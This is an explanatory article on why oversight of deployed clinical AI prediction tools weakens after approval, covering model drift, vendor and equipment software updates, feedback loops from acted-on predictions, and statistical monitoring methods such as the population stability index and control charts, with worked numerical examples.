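# Why AI governance fails after deployment: model drift, vendor updates, reviewer fatigue and the gap between approval and oversight

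## What an approval covers and what oversight adds

AI governance is the set of rules, committees and checks through which public authorities and organisations decide which AI systems people may use, and on what terms. Most of that work happens before a system goes into service. Staff test the model, look for bias, trace where the data go and write a risk assessment before somebody approves the system. It may then run for years. During that time the patients or customers change, the vendor revises the product and reviewers get used to its outputs, but the risk assessment still describes the system as it was when it was approved.

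An *approval* is a decision, by a regulator or by the organisation itself, that a system may go into use. It rests on evidence from before that date. *Oversight* is the continuing work of observing the system in use, judging whether it is still acceptable, and changing or stopping it if it is not. The *vendor* is the company that makes or hosts the product, and the *deploying organisation* is the hospital, bank, agency or firm that puts it to use. (A hospital that builds its own model is both at once.)

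### Who approves what

Three kinds of approval are common, and each covers something different. A regulator's clearance covers the product as the vendor describes it, for a stated purpose, wherever the vendor sells it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration clears medical devices, including software, although the law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The regulator does not inspect the hospital wards where the product will be used.

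An internal committee's sign-off is narrower, covering one tool for one use in one organisation. Deepti Pandita (2025), chief medical information officer at the Californian health system UCI Health, argues that a hospital should "review and approve every AI solution before deployment", with nursing, operations, risk and compliance staff involved. Such committees are now common. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of US acute care hospitals, about half of which replied. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 66% named a dedicated committee or task force among the bodies responsible for evaluating it.

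A purchasing review covers price, security, contract terms and any performance figures the vendor supplies. It may miss a model, because a new tool can arrive as a feature of software that the hospital bought years earlier. In the same survey, 80% of the hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplies their electronic health record.

Hospitals also report some oversight. According to Chang and colleagues, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch, but only 58% did so for all or most of them. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how well hospitals monitor their models.

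### The inference behind a signature

An approval is based on a test of one version of the model, on one population, in one workflow (the steps by which staff receive an output and act on it). The person who signs the approval assumes that the result will hold in later use. That is reasonable while the version, population and workflow all stay the same. Once any of them changes, the system may still work, but the test no longer shows that it does.

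Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) write in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a single test of a clinical prediction model on outside patients is "only a snapshot", because patient populations differ, hospitals measure things differently, and both change over time. The differences between hospitals can be large even for one disease. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of the patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. Good results from dozens of places would be reassuring, they add, but would not guarantee good results at the next place or in the next year. The practical advice is to test a model locally before use and then keep measuring its performance. This is milder than the paper's title, which, taken literally, would prevent a hospital from ever approving a model.

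In *Why Healthcare AI Governance Breaks Down After Deployment* (June 2026), Walia and Rawal, two technologists who work with health systems, apply the same reasoning to hospital governance as a whole. They argue that governance that looked solid before launch starts to weaken a few months later. The AI in use is "not quite the AI that was reviewed", and the people responsible for it have no easy way to tell. Patient populations change, vendors release updates on their own schedule, and clinicians rely on suggestions more than the designers intended. A required human check becomes just a click on "approve", and a clinician who notices something odd often does not know whom to tell.

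Walia and Rawal write from experience with clients and give no data. Their claims are therefore hypotheses, each of which needs its own measurements, and some may prove much stronger than others. The academic literature offers little more evidence. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that health systems do govern AI after deployment, but unevenly, and that published evidence from tools in routine care is scarce.

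### An imaginary risk tool

Weighing such evidence requires a few measures, which are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a hospital runs a tool that estimates each patient's risk of a serious event and alerts a nurse when the risk passes a set threshold. The tool scores 10,000 patients a month, and 500 of them (5%) later have the event.

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the event whom the tool flags. At 80% sensitivity, it flags 400 and misses 100. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the event whom the tool does not flag. At 90% specificity, it does not flag 8,550 of the other 9,500 and raises false alerts on 950.

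| | Event occurs | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| No alert | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

So 400 of the 1,350 alerts are correct, or about 30%. The nurse gets more than two false alarms for every real one, even though the tool's sensitivity and specificity look respectable.

If the same tool is used unaltered in a hospital where only 2% of patients have the event, its sensitivity and specificity stay at 80% and 90%. Among 10,000 patients, it flags 160 of the 200 real cases and raises 980 false alerts. Only 14% of alerts are correct, so the nurse gets about six false alarms for every real one. An approval that quoted only sensitivity and specificity would be the same for both hospitals.

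Real tools do no better. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of that model across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a threshold that suited one site would have been badly wrong at another, even though each site had already tuned the model on local patients.

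Two reports on the same product can also differ widely, without any change in the product, because they count different things. In those percentages, each hospital stay counts once, but the model issues a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, only 2% to 4% were followed by sepsis within four hours.

**Discrimination** is how well a model ranks patients who have the event above patients who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the event a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, the AUROC does not depend on where the hospital sets the threshold.

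A model can rank patients well by relying on the wrong information. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that looked for hip fractures in X-rays and scored 0.78 on how well it ranked patients. When researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the score fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner type and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. The model had apparently relied largely on traces of how the hospital had handled the patients. If the hospital bought new scanners or changed its rule for urgent orders, the original score would mean little.

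**Calibration** is how closely predicted risks match the frequencies that occur. If the tool gives 1,000 patients a risk of 10%, about 100 of them should have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, since doubling every predicted risk would leave the ranking unchanged. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a British study of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on 2 million patients. The well-calibrated model had an AUROC of 0.771, and the other, which overestimated risk, had 0.776. A committee that compared only the AUROCs would have slightly preferred the second model. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, that model would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated one would select 110.

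Two numbers summarise calibration. The *intercept* should be 0; a negative value means the predicted risks are too high on average, and a positive one means they are too low. The *slope* should be 1; a value below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. In the same paper, a model for obstructed coronary arteries had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 on patients in Innsbruck. In the formula given in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, the logarithm of the true odds equals the logarithm of the predicted odds plus the intercept, so an intercept of −1.04 means the true odds are about 35% of the predicted odds. If the error were the same at every level of risk, a predicted risk of 50% would correspond to a real risk of about 26%.

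All these measures need an **outcome label**, the later finding on whether the event happened. Death is easy to label, but whether a patient had sepsis depends on the definition used. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one set of predictions from the Epic model, for 198,494 encounters in one Massachusetts health system, against three definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting (2,366 encounters with sepsis), 0.89 under the one most common in research (5,832), and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance (3,881). A hospital that switched definitions between approval and review could easily mistake the difference for a decline in the model's performance.

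### Failures that were there on the first day

Some failures discovered after launch occur in tools that were poor from the start, and a better approval would have caught them. This explanation is a serious rival to Walia and Rawal's thesis, and it calls for more testing before approval, whereas they would put the effort into monitoring afterwards.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018 and adopted by hundreds of hospitals, is a good example of a model that had flaws from the start. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises an outside test on 38,455 hospitalisations, which found an AUROC of 0.63 and a sensitivity of 33%, with 12% of alerts correct. Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons. The model took antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may well suspect an infection already. Epic had also checked the model's predictions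 against labels that were not clinical definitions of sepsis. The second version's many false alerts did not take time to develop either, since the researchers began counting immediately after each site switched it on.

A stronger approval is also possible. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently from March to August 2024. The model scored patients in real time, but clinicians did not see the scores, and the health system had not yet decided whether to use them. The weekly figures showed no decline. This is mildly reassuring about stability, but the test was easy because it lasted less than six months and the version and its settings stayed fixed.

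Measuring the same model at different times, with everything else held constant, can tell the two explanations apart. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Mind the Performance Gap*, at the University of Michigan, with a model that predicts a hospital-acquired gut infection. They had tested it on 2019-20 records from a research database, where staff had had time to complete and correct the entries. In 2020-21 they ran it on live data, again without showing clinicians the scores, and the AUROC fell from 0.778 to 0.767. When they pulled the 2020-21 records again, this time through the research database, the AUROC was 0.783.

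The total fall of 0.011 therefore splits into two parts:

- change over time, with the same database in both years: 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005, a slight improvement;
- difference between the research database and the live feed, in the same year: 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016, a loss.

The passage of a year did not lower performance on this measure. The loss came from the live data feed and would have been present on the first day of use. The total loss is small enough that it could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −0.033 to 0.056), so the study is better evidence for the method than for the size of the effect.

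Calibration, by contrast, worsened almost entirely with time. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened (lower is better), rose from 0.163 to 0.189. With data from the research database instead of the live feed, the later year's score was still 0.186, so the live feed accounted for little of the change. Fewer than 1 in 100 patients caught the infection, and for so rare an event a score of 0.163 means that the predicted risks were already far too high in the original test, before the model was launched.

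A deploying organisation can tell these causes of failure apart only if it keeps the right records: results from the first weeks of live use, later results measured with the same label and unit of counting, and the dates of vendor updates. Poor results in the first weeks suggest a problem with the approval. Good results that decline while the version stays the same suggest a change in the patients, the data or the way staff work. A sudden change on the date of an update suggests a problem with the vendor's new version, which the approval committee could not have tested because it did not yet exist. A hospital that first measures its tool eighteen months after launch and finds that it performs badly cannot tell which of these happened.

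## How an unchanged model loses accuracy

*Model drift* is a fall in the accuracy of an unchanged model because the data or the world around it have changed. A frozen model, whose parameters and alert threshold nobody has touched, gives the same output for the same inputs however long it runs. But different inputs may start to reach it, and patients with the same inputs may start to fare differently. (A vendor can also change the product itself, which is a separate problem.)

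### What can change around a frozen model

Write *x* for everything the model receives about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The patients whom a hospital sees in a given month follow a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome. It splits in two ways:

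P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(y | x) is the risk for a patient with inputs x, which is what a risk model estimates.

In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a hospital opens a geriatric ward. An 80-year-old with a certain set of results is at the same risk as before, but the hospital sees more such patients. If the model's estimates for them were right, they are still right. If the model had few old patients in its training data and estimates their risks badly, it now makes more bad estimates. The AUROC can also rise or fall without any fault in the model, because a varied group of patients is easier to rank than a group of similar ones.

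In *label shift*, the outcome becomes more or less common, so P(y) changes, but patients who have it look the same as before, so P(x | y) stays constant. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of influenza. The share of flu patients who cough may stay the same all year, but a cough is much stronger evidence of flu during flu season.

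*Concept drift* is a change in P(y | x). If a new treatment saves patients who would have died, a mortality model trained on older records overestimates their risk. Label shift also changes P(y | x), so the definitions overlap, but it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so one correction can undo it. A new treatment may help some patients a lot and others not at all, in which case a single correction would not be enough.

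Finally, staff or machines may record the same patients differently. In the notation, this is a change in x, but it deserves separate treatment because the hospital causes it and can often repair it. Adam and colleagues studied intensive care records from a Boston hospital that had replaced its record system in 2008. Earlier researchers had found an extreme fall in a model's AUROC that year. The fall did not appear once Adam and colleagues matched the old and new codes for the same measurements.

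A model can also implicitly rely on which data staff choose to record. A doctor who orders a blood test is often worried about the patient, so even the existence of a result is informative. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, a review of methods, warns that such links may not last or hold elsewhere, since guidelines change and monitoring differs between units. Launching a model can also break these links, because staff become far more likely to record the inputs it uses.

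### When the event becomes rarer

Label shift can leave a nurse checking a larger proportion of false alerts. Suppose the imaginary risk tool keeps its 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but the share of patients with the event falls from 5% to 2% over two years and nothing else changes. The share of alerts that are correct then falls from about 30% to 14%, the same difference as between the two hospitals with those event rates.

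Out of 10,000 patients a month, the number with the event falls by 60%, from 500 to 200, but the number of alerts falls only from 1,350 to 1,140. Alerts fall less because most of them were false to begin with, and the patients who set off those false alerts are still in the population.

The AUROC stays the same, but calibration gets worse. The overall odds of the event fall from 1/19 to 1/49, so each patient's true odds are now 19/49, or 39%, of the odds the tool estimates. The calibration intercept drops from 0 to the natural logarithm of 19/49, about −0.95, while the slope stays at 1. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% now has a true risk of about 4%. Somebody who noticed the error could correct it by subtracting 0.95 from every patient's predicted log odds.

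### Four frozen systems in one organisation

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months. Their parameters, input definitions and thresholds stayed the same throughout. System A scored inpatients' risk of transfer to intensive care, producing 1.24 million predictions for about 105,000 patients. System B gave sepsis alerts, System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D predicted bad outcomes from CT and MR images.

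The three values in each cell of the table come from the test before launch, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept | Wait for the outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: intensive care transfer | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 | 1 to 3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 | 3 to 14 days |
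| C: diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D: imaging | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 | 7 to 30 days |

All four came to overestimate risk. System A's intercept of −0.36 means that true odds were on average about 70% of predicted odds. If the error were the same for everyone, a predicted risk of 20% would correspond to a true risk of about 15%. The low slope means the highest predictions were further off than that.

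In Systems A and B, calibration worsened before discrimination did. During the first six months, their AUROCs fell by only 0.01, within the margin of error, while their calibration slopes fell by 0.13. Kopanitsa found the same order when defining the early period as the first three or nine months. System D fits this pattern less well. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the early period and by 0.07 overall, more than any other system's, while its slope fell the least. A hospital would have been slow to notice the problem in A and B if it monitored only AUROC, and might have underestimated the problem in D if it monitored only calibration.

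Kopanitsa then looked at factors that might track the decline in the calibration slope, including patient mix (demographics and outcome frequency) and the state of the data feed (how many inputs were missing when the model ran, how late they arrived, and which were available). The data feed tracked the decline much better than patient mix did. For System A, the standardised coefficient was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.35 for late ones, against −0.18 for outcome frequency and −0.05 for demographics. A negative value means that the slope fell as the indicator rose. Across the systems, measures of the data feed explained a further 21% to 28% of the variation in performance, compared with 5% to 7% for measures of patient mix.

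In Systems A and B, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and form fields that staff had not yet completed, rather than a random selection. Without a recent blood pressure reading, a model that uses one must rely on an older reading or a default value. This could plausibly make an unchanged model less accurate even when its patients stay much the same.

There are good reasons for caution, some of which Kopanitsa states. All four systems belong to one organisation, and the paper does not name them or their vendors, so outsiders cannot check whether their inputs or users were unusual. The analysis shows only associations. An event that affected the whole organisation may have caused both the missing inputs and the poor calibration. The results held when Kopanitsa left out each system in turn, but that check cannot rule out a cause common to all four.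 The measures of patient mix were also coarse, so they could have missed a subtle change in who was being treated.

Part of the early loss may come from the move to live data rather than from drift. At the University of Michigan, the model for hospital-acquired gut infection did worse on live data than on records from the research database for the same year, and Kopanitsa's comparison of test results with early use could include a similar gap. The decline between early and later use is harder to explain this way, because the live feed was already in place in both periods. System A's calibration slope still fell by another 0.17 after the first six months. Kopanitsa describes the work as a conceptual and methodological contribution and warns against treating its rates of decline as universal.

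### A software upgrade to the mammography machines

The cause is much clearer in a case from breast screening in the Grampian region of Scotland. Researchers there ran Mia, a commercial AI product from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on the mammograms of 55,916 women screened between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia gives each woman's images a score between 0 and 1, and a score at or above a threshold counts as advice to recall her for further tests. The images were old, so the results did not affect any woman's care.

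With the vendor's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service actually recalled. Nobody had evaluated Mia on that model of mammography machine before, and the threshold was unusable from the start.

The vendor then used local data to set a higher threshold, which exposed a second problem. While the machines ran version 1.7 of their own software, the AI's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2%. After an upgrade to version 1.8, it was between 23.8% and 38.6%, although the AI had not changed. The first human reader's monthly rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it, so whatever the new software did to the images did not cause a similar rise in human recalls.

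The service upgraded four machines at different times, and on each one the jump coincided with the upgrade. A change in the women attending, or in how staff took the images, is unlikely to have coincided with all four upgrades. This makes the evidence for cause and effect stronger than Kopanitsa's, even though it comes from one product at one service.

The fix was to use separate thresholds for images from before the upgrade (0.27) and after it (0.43). On the images that the vendor had not used to set thresholds, the AI then recalled 13.0% of women and flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found. The first human reader had recalled 5.4% of women and flagged 261 of those cancers. The upgrade seems mainly to have raised the AI's scores while leaving it able to rank women usefully.

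Even so, finding the new threshold took a lot of data. The vendor asked for 35 more cancer cases from after the upgrade to make the estimate more stable. At this service's rate of about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, collecting these would take more than 4,000 screens. During that time, an AI in real use would be sending a quarter or more of all women for further tests. An approval committee that tracked only the AI's version number would have had no reason to check for the problem.

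*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for Google's mammography AI. In a retrospective test on 115,973 women in England, the AI recalled 10.9% of those imaged on the machine type used in Grampian and 6.3% of those imaged on an older type from the same manufacturer. The test compared two generations of machine rather than one machine before and after an upgrade, so the result is a parallel, not a replication.

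The team then ran the AI silently at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023-24, with thresholds based on images from about 2016. Within two weeks, the AI was recalling 11.3% of cases at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the thresholds, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%, still above the human rates. The AI ranked breasts by likelihood of cancer as well as it had on the older images, with an AUROC of 0.98 both times. Kelly and colleagues suspect causes including newer machines, human readers who had become more selective, and a different mix of cases.

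Some claims that mammography AI works across different equipment are compatible with this, because an AI can rank women well on every machine and still need a different threshold on each. For example, Sharma and Ng (2023) concluded that AI has potential as an independent reader across different screening programmes and mammography equipment. The study's corresponding author worked for Mia's vendor.

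### The Epic sepsis model: never worked here, or stopped working?

Most of the evidence on the first version of Epic's sepsis model points to a failure other than drift, though people often cite the model as an example of drift. In the outside test that found an AUROC of 0.63, published in 2021, the model also raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. The test included no earlier period of good performance at that hospital, so it does not show a decline.

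Later measurements suggest that the old model's performance depended more on where it was used than on when. Wong and colleagues tested the second version at four health systems between 2023 and 2025 and left the first version running in the background. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 at the weakest site to 0.84 at the best. It had scored 0.63 in its first widely known outside test, in 2021, though that test used other patients and another definition of sepsis, so the figures are only roughly comparable. They show no obvious decay in a model that never worked well at some hospitals and was passable at others.

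The COVID-19 pandemic brought a sudden rise in alerts from the first version of the sepsis model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that 9% of patients set off an alert on a given day three weeks before their hospital's first COVID-19 case, and 21% did three weeks after it. The daily number of alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

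Cancelled surgery explains part of the rise, because it removed many healthier patients from the wards. If all 953 patients who would have set off alerts anyway had been among the 6,634 who remained, the share of patients setting off alerts would have risen to 14%. The rest of the rise must come from sicker patients, from COVID-19 producing the signs that the model uses to predict sepsis, or from both. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The nurses' complaint was still fair, because even accurate alerts burden an overstretched ward, and a workflow built for bacterial sepsis may not suit patients with a virus.

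Epic released the second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, whereas the first used a simpler regression formula. Hospitals can also tune it on data from their own past patients. At all four sites it did better than the first version on every measure, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

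### Models that kept their accuracy

Several models have stayed accurate over time. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017, then applied it unchanged to records from the next six years. Its AUROC was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 afterwards, with dips mainly between 2020 and 2022. Retraining the model every six months raised the average to 0.893, and retraining it every three months did no better, at 0.892.

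The same model became much worse at forecasting the number of beds needed each day, a task that depends on calibration. The forecast adds up patients' risks, and its average daily error rose from 0.04 in the training data to 7.42 in the simulation. The training figure makes the model's initial accuracy look better than it was, because fitting a model usually makes its total predictions nearly match the total in its training data. Still, the decline would have been a problem for a hospital that used the model to plan beds, but much less so for one that used it to rank patients.

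A model can lose accuracy slowly enough to cause little concern. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* considers a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the gap of nearly a decade was associated with one more missed case and seven more false alarms. Whether that decline is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed case causes.

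Many changes in the inputs do no harm. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) compared leading AI models with radiologists on 28,278 screening mammograms. When the X-ray exposure was one standard deviation higher, the combined AI models' specificity was 4.5% lower, while the radiologists' was not detectably different. Stronger compression of the breast was associated with lower specificity among radiologists but had no detectable effect on the AI. A hospital that raised an alarm at every change in its data would raise many false alarms, and it could not rely on its radiologists' experience to identify which changes affect the AI's accuracy.

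By comparison, Kopanitsa's systems seem unusually prone to losing accuracy. Three of the four lost between 0.04 and 0.07 of AUROC within two years, while the admission model lost none on average over six years and Google's AI ranked images from 2023 as accurately as those from 2016. One possible reason is that Systems A and B rely on measurements from the last few hours, which are the first to go missing when staff change their routines. The results are more consistent for calibration, which worsened in the admission model, the Michigan infection model and all four of Kopanitsa's systems.

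### When predictions change the outcomes

All the cases so far leave out the effect of the model's own predictions on outcomes. Hospitals buy risk models so that staff will act on the predictions, and if the action works, the outcomes change.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. A doctor sees a high prediction and gives fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not drop to a dangerous level. The data then show a high predicted risk and no event, just as they would for a false alarm.

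The imaginary risk tool would look less accurate in an audit if its alerts helped prevent events. Each month, it flags 400 of the 500 patients who would have the event without treatment and raises 950 false alerts. If prompt treatment then prevents the event in 100 of those 400, a later audit will find events in 300 of the 1,350 flagged patients and in the 100 patients the tool missed. The share of correct alerts will appear to have fallen from 30% to 22%, and sensitivity from 80% to 75%. The tool will also seem to overestimate risk, because it predicted 500 events and only 400 occurred.

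This matters for Kopanitsa's results because all four systems drifted towards overestimation and the study did not model the effect of treatment. Outcome frequencies barely changed (in System A they stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%), which is evidence against prevention as the main explanation. Prevention could still be the main explanation if patients were sicker but received better treatment, because the frequency could then stay the same.

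Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that requires antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a patient who might not otherwise have counted as a case may become one. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the second version's accuracy. They offer some reassurance, as the recorded frequency of sepsis did not change at any site after the launch, and every site had already been using alerts from the first version.

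Retraining a model on such data makes the problem worse. If treatment has saved most of the patients with a certain warning sign, the retrained model associates the sign with low risk and gives the next such patient a low score. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this "updating away useful signals". Successful prevention makes the original model look miscalibrated, and retraining it to correct this can remove the signal that made prevention possible.

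Adam and colleagues simulated a more harmful version, in which a false prediction causes the outcome it predicted. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctors believe it and switch from curative to palliative care, and the patient dies. The simulation used the records of 31,269 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. In each round, the model made predictions for new patients. When it wrongly predicted death, the simulation changed the record to a death, either every time or with a set probability representing the doctors' trust in the model. The researchers then retrained the model on the altered records and reset its threshold to keep the false alarm rate, as measured on those records, at the chosen level.

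A model retrained every year did much better than one frozen in 1997 when the records were clean, but worse when they were altered. In another run, the AUROC remained stable over dozens of updates while the false alarm rate kept rising among patients whose records the simulation had not altered. Resetting the threshold did not stop the rise, because many false alarms now appeared in the data as deaths the model had correctly predicted. The effect was even stronger when the threshold was left fixed. Retraining on the past year alone, which earlier researchers had recommended as the quickest way to adapt to a new record system, was one of the worst choices here.

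This is a worst-case analysis, as Adam and colleagues acknowledge. Few doctors would change a patient's care based on a model's prediction alone, and fewer patients would die as a result than in the simulation. When the simulated doctors trusted the model less, the false alarm rate generally rose more slowly. Leaving all patients the model had flagged out of the retraining data also helped, and came closest to the ideal of removing exactly the false records.

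*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) makes less extreme assumptions. It uses data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, and varies how often clinicians follow the model and how well their treatment works. When the threshold was set to catch 90% of deaths, retraining a mortality model once lowered its specificity by 9% to 39%. The range is wide because little is known beforehand about how often clinicians will follow the model or how well treatment will work.

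Models can also spoil each other's data. In the same simulations, a mortality model built after a kidney injury model was in use lost 8% to 15% in specificity, because some patients in its training data had already benefited from the other model's warnings. When both ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. If a hospital approves each tool separately, on its own evidence, nothing in that process prompts it to check for these effects.

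There is little evidence from real use. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a 2026 review, reports the experience of Day and colleagues with an AI already in clinical use. Staff classified cases after seeing the AI's suggestions, and their classifications were then used to train the next version. This distorted the new version's apparent performance because the answers treated as correct came partly from the AI. The review suggests testing later versions on independent cases reviewed by humans.

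The theory of *performative prediction*, which is about predictions that change what they predict, covers such loops well beyond medicine. *Performative Prediction* (2023) cites a result by Taori and Hashimoto that, in a simple model of how bias grows through retraining, consistent calibration is enough to keep the loop stable. Unfortunately, deployed clinical models seem to lose calibration more readily than any other property.

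An ordinary patient record does not show whether a prediction influenced the treatment. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid, one of the researchers behind the simulations on 130,000 admissions, recommends that health systems start tracking which patients predictions have affected. Without such tracking, an analyst who finds fewer events than the model predicted cannot tell whether the model has drifted or its predictions have helped save lives.

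## Why monitoring finds the loss late or not at all

The only way to learn that a frozen model has lost accuracy is to measure its accuracy after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI-based health care tools registered with the FDA. Even a hospital that monitors its tools conscientiously can find a serious loss a year late, largely for mathematical reasons.

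### The parts of a monitor

A monitor consists of a log, a reference, an alarm rule and somebody who reads the alarms. For the imaginary risk tool, the log would record each patient's inputs and predicted risk, the model version, whether an alert went out, what staff did about it and, later, whether the predicted event happened.

The reference is what the hospital compares new results with, usually the approval test or the first weeks of live use. The choice of reference affects what a monitor shows. At the University of Michigan, for example, a monitor that used the research database's result as its reference would have shown a small loss on the first day.

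The alarm rule sets how far a result may stray from the reference before triggering an alarm. A stricter rule catches smaller losses but raises more false alarms. The alarm then has to reach someone with the authority to act on it.

### Watching the inputs

Inputs are the easiest thing to monitor because they are available at once. Banks have long done this for credit scorecards with the *population stability index* (PSI), which, as *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* explains, compares the present population with the one on which the bank developed the scorecard. The analyst sorts people into bins and calculates

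PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

where q is a bin's share of the reference population and p is its share now. The PSI is 0 if nothing has changed, and every change in a bin's share adds to it. Suppose that the risk tool's patients have become older:

| Age | Reference share (q) | Current share (p) | p − q | ln(p/q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.288 | 0.0288 |
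| 50 to 69 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 and over | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.0405 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.0693 |

A common rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.10 needs no action and one above 0.25 needs an investigation. Nobody following that rule would look into this change, even though the share of patients over 70 has risen by half.

The rule has little theory behind it and ignores sample size. If a clinic draws two samples of 100 patients from the same population and sorts them into ten bins, the PSI will average about 0.18 by chance. With 10,000 patients in each sample, it will average about 0.002. A small clinic using the same cut-off as a large hospital will therefore get frequent false alarms, while the hospital can miss changes that are far too big to be chance.

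A hospital can also calculate the PSI for a model's outputs. This would have worked well in the Grampian breast screening case. A rise in the AI's recall rate from 11% to 31%, roughly the midpoints of the ranges before and after the upgrade, gives a PSI of 0.26.

The PSI works badly when the event becomes rarer. In the earlier example, the share of the risk tool's alerts that are correct roughly halves, but the share of patients who set off an alert falls only from 13.5% to 11.4%, which gives a PSI of 0.004. A new treatment that changes patients' risks without changing their test results would leave the PSI at 0.

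Dolin and colleagues therefore propose separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. The performance test checks whether accuracy has fallen by more than a margin the organisation chose in advance, so a trivial fall does not raise an alarm just because the sample is huge. However, this test needs outcome labels.

### Watching the outcomes

The traditional tool for tracking outcomes is the *control chart*, which factories have used for a century. It plots a result over time, with limits that show how much variation to expect from chance.

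If a screening tool has a sensitivity of 90% at approval and the hospital sees 50 true cases a month, the standard deviation of the measured monthly sensitivity is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 4.2 percentage points. The usual alarm limit is three standard deviations below the average, which is 77.3%. If the tool's real sensitivity falls to 80%, the chance of an alarm is about 29% in any month, so the hospital will wait three to four months for one on average.

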